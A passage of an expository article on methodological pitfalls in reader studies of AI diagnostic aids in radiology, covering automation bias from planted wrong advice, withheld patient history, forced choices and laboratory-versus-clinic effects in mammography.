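In the experiment, the AI lowered the radiologists' sensitivity. With it, they found 16 cancers that they had previously missed but missed 39 that they had previously found. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists had gradually noticed how common cancer was and lowered their threshold, and that the AI then moved their threshold back towards its own.

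In ordinary screening, however, radiologists start from a sensitivity of about 61%. The AI alone flagged 69% of the cancers, so if readers shift towards its threshold, their sensitivity could rise. The same aid might therefore lower sensitivity in the laboratory but raise it in the clinic. In that case, reweighting the experiment's results would wrongly predict a decrease in the clinic.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues did not test this directly, and prevalence cannot explain all of the difference from the original screening. In the normal model, lowering the threshold to raise sensitivity from 61% to 81% would reduce specificity from 98% to about 93%, but it fell to 67%. The radiologists in the experiment were not the original ones, and they had no earlier images, biopsy history or symptoms to go on. They also always read without AI first, so some of the change in the second session may have come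 from practice.

Willis (2012) found a similar problem without AI. When junior doctors interpreted X-rays, their sensitivity, specificity and likelihood ratios changed with prevalence, most plausibly because they adjusted their threshold in response to earlier results.

### The AI's error rate as an experimental choice

Researchers often set the AI's error rate as well as the prevalence. Let e be the share of cases with wrong advice, g the number of points that correct advice adds to accuracy, and h the number that wrong advice subtracts. As a special case of the case-mix formula,

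net effect = (1 − e) × g − e × h.

An aid has no net effect on accuracy when its error rate is g / (g + h), where g is the accuracy gained when the aid is right and h is the accuracy lost when it is wrong. If g is 5 percentage points and h is 20, that rate is 20%. At an error rate of 50%, the aid lowers accuracy by 7.5 points, and at 5%, it raises accuracy by 3.75.

The formula treats g and h as fixed, but they depend on how much people trust the advice. If an AI makes errors at the same rate e on diseased and healthy cases, a positive call has a likelihood ratio of (1 − e) / e. That is 19 at an error rate of 5%, 3 at 25% and 1 at 50%, where the advice contains no information. People who know this should ignore it, which would make both g and h zero. The aid would then do no harm, whereas the formula with fixed g and h gives a loss of 7.5 points.

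At an error rate of 5%, people have good reason to follow the advice even when they initially disagree. Doing so raises g, but it also raises h because they will follow the rare mistakes too. For example, if g rises to 8 and h to 40, the net effect is +5.6 points, although each piece of wrong advice does twice as much damage. An experiment with many planted errors exposes people to wrong advice more often than clinical practice does, but it may therefore underestimate how readily they would follow that advice in a clinic.

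People can adjust only if they find out when the AI was wrong. Participants in experiments often get no feedback, and clinicians get only partial feedback at best, since they may not learn for years that they missed a cancer. Their trust may depend more on what someone told them about the AI, or on how many marks it makes. *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, a 2026 chest X-ray experiment, compared high-sensitivity and high-specificity versions of the software. Only the high-specificity version significantly improved experts' sensitivity. Experts may have relied less on the high-sensitivity version because it marked so much.

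The timing of the computer's advice also matters. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), participants searched for cancer in mammograms, few of which showed it. They missed fewer cancers overall, and raised no more false alarms, when they searched before seeing the computer's marks than when the marks were there from the start.

### Early experiments with planted wrong advice

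Automation bias means giving an automated aid's output more weight than it deserves, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the aid did not flag. Researchers first described it in aviation. They often measure it in medicine by planting errors in the aid's advice.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant diagnosed eight chest X-rays, each of which came with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants it came from an AI and others it came from an experienced radiologist. They described both sources as performing on par with experts.

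The supposed source of the advice had no significant effect on accuracy, although radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought it came from an AI. Wrong advice had a large effect on accuracy. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both, which implies that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses. The other physicians accepted about 62%.

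Gaube and colleagues call participants who always followed wrong advice "susceptible" and those who never did "critical". But each participant saw only two cases with wrong advice, which is too few to establish a stable trait. If every radiologist had accepted wrong advice half the time at random, 25% would have accepted both wrong diagnoses and 25% would have rejected both, very close to the actual figures.

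In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Experience | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong |
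|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, even very experienced radiologists did much worse with wrong suggestions, though the study included only five such radiologists. A wrong BI-RADS category is also not the same as a missed cancer, since the category guides the next step in care and is not a diagnosis.

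Neither experiment measured participants' accuracy without advice. If the cases with right and wrong advice were equally difficult, the gap between the two columns equals g + h, or about 60 points for inexperienced radiologists, but the results don't show how much of this is gain and how much is loss. These radiologists averaged about 62% accuracy over the 40 mammograms. The suggestions lowered their accuracy if they would have scored 70% unaided, but raised it if they would have scored 50%, even though 30% of the suggestions were wrong.

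### Newer experiments with unaided readings

Later researchers have compared the same readers' work with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the 2025 experiment with nine readers, false AI marks affected inexperienced readers most. They rated scans without an aneurysm as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

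A 2026 mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues tested whether it matters when radiologists see AI output. They followed wrong output in 36% of manipulated cases when they saw it first, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. When they recorded their own impression before seeing it, they wrongly changed a correct answer in 34%. Heatmaps of the areas that influenced the AI cut both rates by about half, but radiologists still made a biased decision in about one in five manipulated cases.

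Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) used a real product, again from Lunit, in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years of experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and then again with it six weeks later. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 mammograms from healthy women. For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

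For the healthy women whom the AI wrongly marked, however, specificity improved from 21% to 39%. The software gives each mark a score, and readers may have been reassured by low scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one healthy woman whose marks scored between 10 and 35 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly reported a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it. Readers may also have become generally more cautious about reporting suspicious areas in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if no particular mark influenced them.

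### How often wrong advice does harm in practice

These experiments show that wrong advice can mislead clinicians, even very experienced ones, but not how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong. The table applies the error-rate formula to their choices, with g = 5 and h = 20 throughout. The last column is an illustration, not an experimental result.

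| Setting | Share of cases with wrong advice | Net effect if g = 5 and h = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues | 25% | −1.25 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, last 40 cases | 30% | −2.5 |
| Taib and colleagues | 47% | −6.7 |
| Screening, estimated from Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | 4% | +4 |

The screening estimate uses the AI's own accuracy in the Swedish data, where it missed 31% of cancers and flagged 4% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, of whom seven have cancer, it would miss about two cancers and flag about 39 healthy women. The estimate would be higher if the software displayed every mark scoring at least 10, as it did in the British experiment, instead of using the Swedish threshold of 40.

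In screening, the overall error rate can be low despite serious harm, because it mostly reflects results for healthy women. Suppose the 32-point fall in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues found applied to the 31% of cancers that the AI missed in the Swedish data. Overall sensitivity would fall by about 10 points unless the AI also helped readers find other cancers. To offset that fall, the AI would have to raise sensitivity by about 14 points for the cancers it did flag. A second reader might catch some of the mistakes, but the AI can mislead both readers if they see the same output.

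## What is lost when patient history is withheld

Clinicians can catch an AI's mistake only if they see or know something that the AI missed. Much of that knowledge is contextual information that the clinician normally has and the AI does not, such as the patient's symptoms, vital signs, blood tests and earlier images. Many reader studies withhold this information from clinicians.

Suppose an X-ray finding is three times as common in patients with a disease as in patients without it, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Judging by the history, one patient has a 10% chance of disease, or odds of 1 to 9. The finding raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. Another patient has a 40% chance judging by the history, and the same finding raises it to 67%. Someone reading the X-rays without the histories cannot tell these two patients apart.

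The table shows 100 patients of each kind, assuming that the finding appears in 60% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it.

| | History suggests 10% | History suggests 40% | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, with the finding | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Healthy, with the finding | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Probability of disease, given the finding | 25% | 67% | 50% |

If missing the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, doctors should act when the probability of disease is above one third. Doctors who know the histories will act on the finding only in high-risk patients, and will make the right decision for 162 of the 200 patients (81%). Readers without the histories should act on the finding in everyone, and will make the right decision for 150 (75%).

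Withholding the history therefore makes unaided readers look worse than they are in practice. If an AI aid raises their score to 81%, the experiment will show a gain of 6 points, although doctors in a clinic would have reached 81% without the aid.

Readers also lose information they could use to correct the AI. An AI that sees only the images might flag all 60 patients with the finding. Doctors with the histories can overrule it in the 24 low-risk patients, which prevents 18 false alarms but also misses 6 cases. Readers without the histories have no reason to overrule it, so the experiment may underestimate what doctors and the AI can achieve together. These two distortions push the AI's measured effect in opposite directions, and it is hard to predict which will be larger.

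Researchers also leave the history out for practical reasons, besides fairness to the AI. In a systematic review of bias in imaging research, Boone and colleagues explain that hiding earlier findings from readers reduces one kind of bias but makes the task less like daily practice. Including the history also means that someone has to remove identifying details from each patient's notes by hand to protect privacy.

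### An experiment with and without the history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays under the four conditions of a two-by-two design: the X-ray alone, with the patient's history, with AI predictions, and with both.

The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can change what an image means. For example, a cloudy area in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and if the patient has no cough, pneumonia is less likely and cancer more likely. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 research model that was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used no other patient information. It gave a probability for each condition it could detect.

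The 324 cases came from Stanford University's healthcare system. The experiment had three versions, each with a different weakness. In one, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each of four conditions, and never saw a case twice. In another, 33 radiologists each read 60 cases under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. In the third, the remaining 35 radiologists each read 50 cases without AI and then again with it, so that they could not remember AI predictions when working unaided.

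To set the reference standard, five chest radiologists from another hospital examined every case with the history available and estimated the probability of each condition. A condition counted as present if their average estimate was above 50%. The main measure was deviation, the distance between a participant's probability and this standard. For example, a radiologist who gave 70% for a condition that was present had a deviation of 0.30.

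With the patient history, radiologists' average deviation fell by 4.0%, a statistically significant but small improvement. The average deviation across the experiment was about 0.22, so the drop was roughly 0.009, or just under one percentage point of probability.

The AI predictions brought no significant improvement on average, even though the AI alone, with an AUC of 0.85, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that an ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgment would have reached 0.88. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%, so the radiologists did not simply ignore the AI.

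The average combined gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but worse when its prediction was uncertain. They also did better with it when they had been unsure themselves, and worse when they had been confident that the condition was absent.

Readers with the history had the same information as the expert panel whose judgments served as the reference standard, so part of their improvement may reflect agreement with the panel rather than more accurate diagnosis. A panel without the history could instead count a reader as wrong for using the history correctly. Agarwal and colleagues found similar results with several other standards, including one based on the judgments of other participants, but none of these establishes what was wrong with each patient.

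### Underweighting and double counting

To explain why accurate predictions did not help, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combine the AI's evidence with their own. In the model,

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

Someone who combines the evidence correctly gives a weight of 1 to both the AI (b) and their own judgment (d). If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

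The estimated weights were 0.26 on the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 on the radiologist's own assessment (d). Suppose a radiologist gives a 20% chance of disease, and the AI provides separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. The correct probability is then 69%, but a radiologist using the estimated weights would arrive at only 34%.

Automation neglect alone would make the AI less useful, but it would not make decisions worse. A radiologist who adjusts an assessment too little in the right direction will sometimes leave a mistake uncorrected, but will not replace a good decision with a bad one. The researchers therefore needed another explanation for why uncertain predictions did harm.

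Their explanation is signal dependence neglect, which means treating the AI's prediction and one's own judgment as separate evidence when they partly come from the same image. In the earlier example, the shadow on the X-ray raised the low-risk patient's probability from 10% to 25%. If the AI predicts disease because of the same shadow, its prediction adds no new evidence. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice multiplies the odds by 3 again and arrives at 50%.

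This mistake can even lead a radiologist to adjust their estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition and the AI gives a probability of 30%. By itself, this is evidence for the condition. But if the radiologist has seen a shadow that would usually lead the AI to give 70%, a prediction of 30% is evidence against the condition.

The data fit this explanation. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists raised their probabilities on average, whereas correct use of the evidence would have lowered them. A model that included both mistakes fitted better than two alternatives that accounted for the overlap. But the researchers had not preregistered this modelling, and they leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how the AI worked. The direct comparison of accuracy with and without AI does not depend on the model.

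These results are compatible with the experiments in which wrong advice misled radiologists, because people can give an aid too little weight on average and still follow it in cases where it should not change their minds. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should be left to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist with AI.

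### Whether history changes the effect of AI

A two-by-two design can test whether leaving out the history distorts the AI's measured effect. The relevant quantity is the interaction:

interaction = AI's effect with the history − AI's effect without the history.

If patient history mainly improves readers' unaided work, the AI will have less to add once they have it, and the interaction between history and AI assistance, measured in accuracy gains, will be negative. The interaction will be positive if the history mainly helps readers correct the AI.

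Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference in how much radiologists gained from the AI with and without the patient history. The history also had no significant effect on how closely their probabilities matched the AI's. These results offer some reassurance about chest X-ray experiments that leave the history out, at least if the question is whether the AI helps on average.

Patient history is still important, since it improved readings by itself. Withholding it would lead a researcher to underestimate radiologists when measuring their accuracy or asking whether an AI could replace them.

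The result also does not establish that the interaction is zero. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so it is harder to measure than either difference alone. With equal groups and independent decisions, its standard error would be about 1.4 times that of the history effect. An interaction as large as the history effect might therefore go undetected.

An average of zero could also combine opposite effects in different cases, as the AI's average did. For example, the history might help radiologists reject the AI's false alarms for some patients but make its correct warnings redundant for others. Radiologists who misjudge how the AI's evidence overlaps with their own may also be unable to use the history to correct the AI, even if better-trained radiologists could.

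Even the radiologists with the history had no earlier X-rays, because the researchers had selected patients without any. This is realistic for a first visit, but doctors following a known illness often need to know whether a shadow is new. The experiment cannot show how much an AI helps doctors who have earlier X-rays for comparison.

In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) used data from 140 of the radiologists to examine who benefited from the AI. Averaged over 15 diagnostic tasks, its effect on individual radiologists ranged from a loss of 1.3 points to a gain of 1.4 points on a 100-point scale. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit.

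Radiologists who were less accurate without AI did not reliably benefit more from it. Yu and colleagues tested this by measuring each radiologist's unaided skill on one set of cases and the AI's effect on a separate set. This avoids bias from regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. A radiologist who does badly on some cases by chance will probably do better on them next time, even if the AI is useless. When the researchers used the same cases for both measurements, they found a strong but false association between poor unaided performance and benefit from AI.

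The AI's mistakes were a better predictor. Its inaccurate predictions made radiologists less accurate overall and on half of the individual conditions. But Yu and colleagues combined the data from readings with and without the patient's history, so their analysis cannot show whether radiologists who had the history were less likely to be misled by those mistakes.

### When history helps and when it misleads

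Other experiments have found much larger benefits from history. In *Value of Clinical Information on Radiology Reports in Oncological Imaging*, Schön, Sinzig and colleagues (2022) had three radiologists read CT scans from 64 patients with cancer and 20 without. The radiologists first read the scans without any clinical information, then again at least three months later with information from the original scan request. The researchers removed any suspected diagnosis from the request.

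The radiologists' accuracy in detecting a primary tumour, the place where a cancer started, rose from 77% to 87%. Wrong readings fell by 42%, from 57 to 33 out of 252. This is far more than the 4.0% improvement in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, although the two measures are not equivalent. Sensitivity rose from 73% to 83%, and specificity did not fall.

The least experienced radiologist improved most, from 70% to 86%. The share of correct readings rose from 63% to 89% for lung cancer but fell from 74% to 70% for liver cancer, a drop that could easily be due to chance. With only three readers, these results are imprecise. All three read without the information first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

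Clinicians commonly read diagnostic tests with clinical information about the patient, and reviews mostly find that this improves accuracy. According to Schön and colleagues, both Loy and Irwig's *Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests Read With and Without Clinical Information* (2004) and a later review by Castillo and colleagues, *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting*, concluded that it makes readings more accurate across different types of imaging. The size of the gain varies. In two studies that Schön and colleagues cite, accuracy rose from 47% to 58% for detecting acute strokes on CT, but only from 79% to 82% for foot fractures.

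Yapp and colleagues are more cautious in a newer review. They found that some studies show a benefit while others show bias and more false positives, according to Health Imaging's *How does the availability of a thorough clinical history impact radiologists' diagnostic performance?* One possible cause is anchoring, in which people adjust an early impression too little when they see new evidence. Littlefair and colleagues' experiment, in which histories led radiologists to report too many lung nodules, is an example of the harm this can do.

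An inaccurate history can mislead even a reader who reasons perfectly. If a referral note suggests a 40% chance of disease when the true figure is 10%, a reader who then sees the finding from the earlier example will estimate the chance at 67% instead of 25%.

Giving readers the patient history can also raise their measured accuracy without improving how they interpret images. In the example with 200 patients, someone who called every high-risk patient diseased without looking at any X-rays would have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

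The treating doctor usually knows the patient's history already. If the radiologist also used it to reach a conclusion, the treating doctor may count the history twice when combining it with that conclusion. *New methods give better estimates of changes in diagnostic accuracy when prior information is provided* warns that simple comparisons can make the history appear to improve test reading when it actually makes it worse. It proposes comparing the combined accuracy of the history and the test when the reader knows the history and when the reader does not.

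The same comparison would be useful for AI aids. A hospital needs to know whether an aid improves the final decision, which is made after everyone has contributed what they know. The aid's effect on that decision may differ from its effect on the radiologist's report.

Giving every participant a complete history may also make an experiment less realistic. Agarwal and colleagues note that requests from treating doctors vary greatly, with some listing only the main symptom and others giving no clinical information. A written history also spares the doctor the work of collecting it.

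### No option to wait, test or ask

Besides withholding information about the patient, experiments often limit what doctors can do when they are unsure. In practice, doctors can order a test, ask a colleague or wait to see how the patient's condition changes. Many experiments instead require an immediate choice between two answers.

Suppose that treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one each cause 1 unit of harm. A further test causes 0.1 units and always gives the right answer. If the chance of disease is 25%, a doctor who can't order the test should withhold treatment, with an expected harm of 0.25. If the chance is 67%, the doctor should treat, with an expected harm of 0.33. But ordering the test is better in both cases, as it is whenever the chance of disease is between 10% and 90%.

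A forced choice can therefore exaggerate the value of an AI aid. Without the test, perfect advice would save 0.25 for the first patient and 0.33 for the second, but if the test is available, the advice would save only the test's cost of 0.1 for either patient.

Forced choices can also hide harm. If the AI wrongly reassures a doctor about a patient with a 25% chance of disease, the doctor will withhold treatment, as they would have done anyway, so the experiment will show no change. In a clinic, the same advice could persuade the doctor to skip a test that would have found the disease. But a doctor who follows wrong advice may still discover the mistake from a later test, and an experiment that stops at the first decision cannot show this.

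In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) required 32 physicians, most of them still in training, to choose between "treatment red" and "treatment blue" for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The physicians first saw results from a simulated clinical trial, which always favoured red. They then saw a simulated machine learning model's predictions for the individual patient, followed by information about how researchers had trained and tested the model.

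Neither the trial nor the model's training data had included people similar to one of the patients. For this patient, the model predicted no survival benefit from red, and 23 of the 32 physicians switched to blue. When they learned that the model had not been trained on similar patients, their confidence fell, but only three changed their choice again.

Physicians generally followed the model before learning about its quality, which Hussain and colleagues interpret as a sign of automation bias. But for this patient, the physicians had no good evidence for either treatment and had to choose one. In practice, they could have discussed the case with other specialists or asked what mattered most to the patient. The researchers acknowledge that removing the option to defer may be unrealistic, but argue that confidence ratings partly make up for this. However, a low rating cannot show whether a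 physician would have sought more information or what they would have decided afterwards.

Waiting is more dangerous in an emergency. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested a simulated AI system for treating injured children. Their 35 participants were mostly surgeons and emergency physicians. Each participant listened to 12 case reports of about a minute and a half each and decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion, brain surgery or other urgent treatment. They had 30 seconds to decide after each report ended.

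The participants' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70) when the system both summarised the patient's information and recommended treatments as when they had no aid. A summary without recommendations did not significantly improve their decisions. It is unclear how much of the benefit came from the recommendations, because in about a third of the decisions where a recommendation was due, the participant moved on to the next case before it appeared.

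The time limit made the task more like an emergency, but the participants worked alone with a fixed report. At the hospital where the researchers did most of their work, a surgeon and an emergency physician lead the team together while others examine the child and measure vital signs. A colleague might notice that a recommendation is wrong, or the whole team might accept it because it is on a shared screen.

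The participants also could not get more information before deciding. One described weighing the benefit of a CT scan before brain surgery against the risk of delay. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that an AI could help with this choice by estimating how long a result will take and how likely it is to change the recommendation. An experiment that allows only "yes" or "no" to surgery cannot test such an aid.

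### When an experiment can call a decision an error

Sometimes participants lack the information they need to work out the right decision. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers cannot attribute poor results to bias in such cases.

They define a decision problem by what is uncertain, what the participant can do, how the available information relates to the truth and how the researchers will score each choice. A perfectly rational person should be able to use this information to find the choice with the highest expected score. If even that person could not, the researchers have no standard for calling a participant's reasoning faulty.

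The best decision can still have a bad outcome. Taking an umbrella when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain is not a mistake, even if it stays dry. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend comparing participants' choices with the best choices they could have made with the information they had, instead of counting how often those choices turned out well.

In Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment, participants knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often. Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 30% chance that a child needs blood, and the system recommends a transfusion. If the system is right 60% of the time, both for children who need blood and for those who do not, the probability rises to 39%. At 75% accuracy it rises to 56%, and at 95% to 89%. A doctor who would give blood only if the probability were above 50% should reject the advice at the lowest accuracy and accept it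 at the other two.

The right decision also depends on the base rate (how common the condition is among the cases) and the payoffs (how bad each kind of mistake is). Doctors may not know that the researchers chose borderline cases, and they may disagree about how much worse untreated bleeding is than an unnecessary transfusion. If the researchers don't state the base rate and payoffs, two doctors can give different answers even if both reason well.

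Hullman and colleagues examined 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 had at least one condition in which participants received enough information to support such a claim. In the other 29, participants' mistakes may have come from bias, missing information or different ideas of what they were supposed to achieve, and the experiments cannot separate these causes.

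Agarwal and colleagues told their participants more about the AI than many researchers do. They explained that it used only the X-ray, presented figures on its accuracy and showed its output for 50 sample cases. They also offered some radiologists a $120 bonus, scored so that reporting honest probabilities gave them the best chance of winning it. These radiologists' performance did not differ significantly from that of the others.

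On that experiment's main measure, however, an honest estimate did not always score best. If a patient has a 25% chance of disease, reporting 25% gives an expected deviation of 37.5 percentage points, while reporting 0% gives only 25. To check for this kind of problem, the researchers adjusted each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the condition was present under the reference standard, and the pattern of results stayed the same.

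One objection to Hullman and colleagues' argument is that nobody gives doctors exact base rates and payoffs in a clinic either. Experts have to judge these from experience, so an experiment that supplies them may remove part of the skill it is meant to study. But the objection does not strengthen a claim of bias when the study's cases differ from those the experts learned from. Hullman and colleagues' argument also applies only to judgments about how well people reason. Researchers who randomly assign an aid can still measure whether it brings answers closer to the reference standard.

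Withholding patient history affects how to interpret experiments with planted errors. Gaube and colleagues, for example, told participants that the source of the advice performed on par with experts. Someone who believed this and found the X-ray unclear had good reason to follow the advice. The rate at which participants accepted wrong diagnoses therefore measures the damage that wrong advice can do, but does not by itself show that they trusted the advice too much.

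## The same clinicians tested in the clinic and in the laboratory

Case selection, high prevalence and missing history can push an experiment's results in different directions, so their combined effect is hard to predict. A more direct approach is to have the same clinicians judge the same cases twice, once in their normal work and once in an experiment. Any difference in their performance is called the laboratory effect. Researchers have studied it mostly without AI, using mammograms that radiologists had already read in routine screening.

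A reader study can still correctly measure the benefit of an AI aid when clinicians perform differently in the laboratory than in the clinic. If taking part in an experiment raises sensitivity by 10 points both with and without the aid, the difference between aided and unaided readings is still correct. The laboratory effect becomes a problem when researchers compare a laboratory result with a figure from the clinic, or when the effect changes how much the aid can improve performance.

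### Two mammography experiments

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, had nine experienced radiologists each read 276 to 300 mammograms. Each radiologist had personally read some of these in the clinic, and none of the nine had read the rest there. Both sets of mammograms were enriched. The researchers compared the radiologists' laboratory decisions about whether to recall each woman with the original clinical decisions.

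On average, the radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic than in the laboratory (P = .035). They also differed less from one another in the clinic (P < .01). An AI aid that makes readers more alike, for example by moving them all towards the same threshold, therefore has more differences to remove in a laboratory than in a clinic.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, reached a more favourable conclusion about laboratory tests. They studied ten expert readers from the public screening programme in New South Wales, Australia. For each reader, they built a separate set of 200 mammograms that the reader had reported on in the previous five years. They planned each set as follows:

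| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancers that the reader had caught | 10 |
| Cancers that the reader had missed but other readers had caught | 10 |
| Healthy women whom the reader had recalled | 20 |
| Healthy women whom the reader had cleared | 160 |

Missed cancers were rare, so five of the ten sets had fewer than planned, and the researchers made up the number with healthy women.

Five readers read their sets twice, at least four months apart, once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory with the same kind of workstation. They had the women's earlier mammograms both times. The other five read their sets in the laboratory without earlier mammograms. Readers could make the same decisions as in the clinic, had no time limit and did not know how many cancers to expect.

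The researchers measured agreement between each reader's clinical and test decisions with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. W was 0.72 for the workplace test, 0.73 for the laboratory test with earlier mammograms and 0.69 for the laboratory test without them. As a baseline, five other readers read one of the sets twice in the laboratory, and W between their first and second readings was 0.77. By this measure, clinical and test readings agreed almost as well as two test readings did.

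These figures look higher than they are because W does not start from zero. For two readings with similar numbers of tied ratings,

W = (1 + ρ) / 2,

where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if both readings rank the cases identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Two unrelated readings therefore have a W of about 0.5. The correlations were about 0.44 and 0.46 with earlier mammograms, 0.38 without them and 0.54 at baseline. Even in identical conditions, experienced readers often changed their minds about the same images.

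Sensitivity tended to be higher in the laboratory tests than in the clinic, while specificity changed little. Neither difference was statistically significant, but each comparison involved only five readers. With five readers, the exact version of the researchers' statistical test cannot produce a P value below 0.0625, even if all five improve. The lack of significance is therefore very weak evidence that sensitivity stayed the same.

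### Differences between the clinic and the test

The results may conflict partly because some readers had more help in the clinic. Soh and colleagues point out that the radiologists in the 2008 experiment had computer-aided diagnosis, an older kind of software that marks suspicious areas, only for their clinical readings. An earlier comparison by Rutter and Taplin also found higher sensitivity in the clinic, where readers had extra ultrasound and magnification images that were not available in the laboratory. If these aids improved the clinical readings, performance would be worse in the laboratory even if the laboratory setting itself had no effect.

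The software might also explain why radiologists differed less in the clinic, since they all saw marks from the same kind of program. Another possible explanation is that clinics monitor recall rates, which discourages radiologists from recalling far more women than their colleagues.

Gur and colleagues compared the radiologists' accuracy, while Soh and colleagues' main result is how closely two sets of decisions matched. Like the AUC, W depends only on how readers rank the cases, so two sets of decisions can agree well and still differ in sensitivity.

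Where radiologists take a test seems to matter little. In Soh and colleagues' study, readers' test decisions matched their clinical decisions about equally well whether they took the test at work or in the laboratory. *Radiologist Self-training* found no overall difference in performance between test sets read at workshops and at workplaces, across 562 readings by 335 Australian radiologists. The radiologists differed between the two places, and all knew they were taking a test, so the comparison cannot show whether people work differently when a patient depends on the result.

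The evidence that earlier mammograms make a test more realistic is weaker than it looks, because different people read with and without them, and that difference could easily explain a gap of 0.03 or 0.04 in W. According to *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection*, most previous studies found that earlier mammograms reduce false alarms but don't change sensitivity.

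### Regression to the mean in re-reading

The most serious problem is how researchers chose the cases. If a set contains 20 cancers, 10 that the reader caught in the clinic and 10 that the reader missed, clinical sensitivity in that set is 50%, however good the reader is. Suppose the reader has a 70% chance of finding each cancer at each reading. On a second reading, the reader will find about 14 of the 20, and sensitivity will appear to rise from 50% to 70% with no change in skill, effort or threshold.

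This is regression to the mean, and it can work in either direction. Let c be the share of the set's cancers that the reader caught in the clinic, q the chance of finding one of those again, and m the chance of finding one that the reader missed. Then

expected sensitivity on re-reading = c × q + (1 − c) × m.

If all cancers are equally hard to catch, q and m are both 70% in this example. But some cancers are harder than others, so a reader who missed one is more likely to miss it again. The last column of the table therefore uses 85% for q and 35% for m, which still gives an overall sensitivity of 70% when the reader originally caught 70% of the cancers.

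| Clinical sensitivity fixed by the choice of cases | Re-reading if all cancers are equally hard | Re-reading if some are harder |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 60% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 70% | 80% |

The laboratory looks better than the clinic in the first row and worse in the last, but it has no effect in either row.

Soh and colleagues' baseline gives some idea of how much of their result this could explain. The five baseline readers used a set that included the full ten cancers caught and ten missed by another reader. They found 70% of the cancers in both readings. A reader whose sensitivity rose from 50% to around 70% would therefore only have matched colleagues whose past decisions had not been used to choose the cases.

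A real laboratory effect is still possible. The baseline readings also took place in a laboratory, so the 70% may be higher than those readers would have achieved in a clinic. Separating a laboratory effect from selection would require a second clinical reading of the same cancers. Some sets had fewer missed cancers, which allows a partial check. A reader with ten caught cancers and five missed ones starts from 67%, so if selection is the main cause, that reader's sensitivity should rise less than that of readers who start from 50%.

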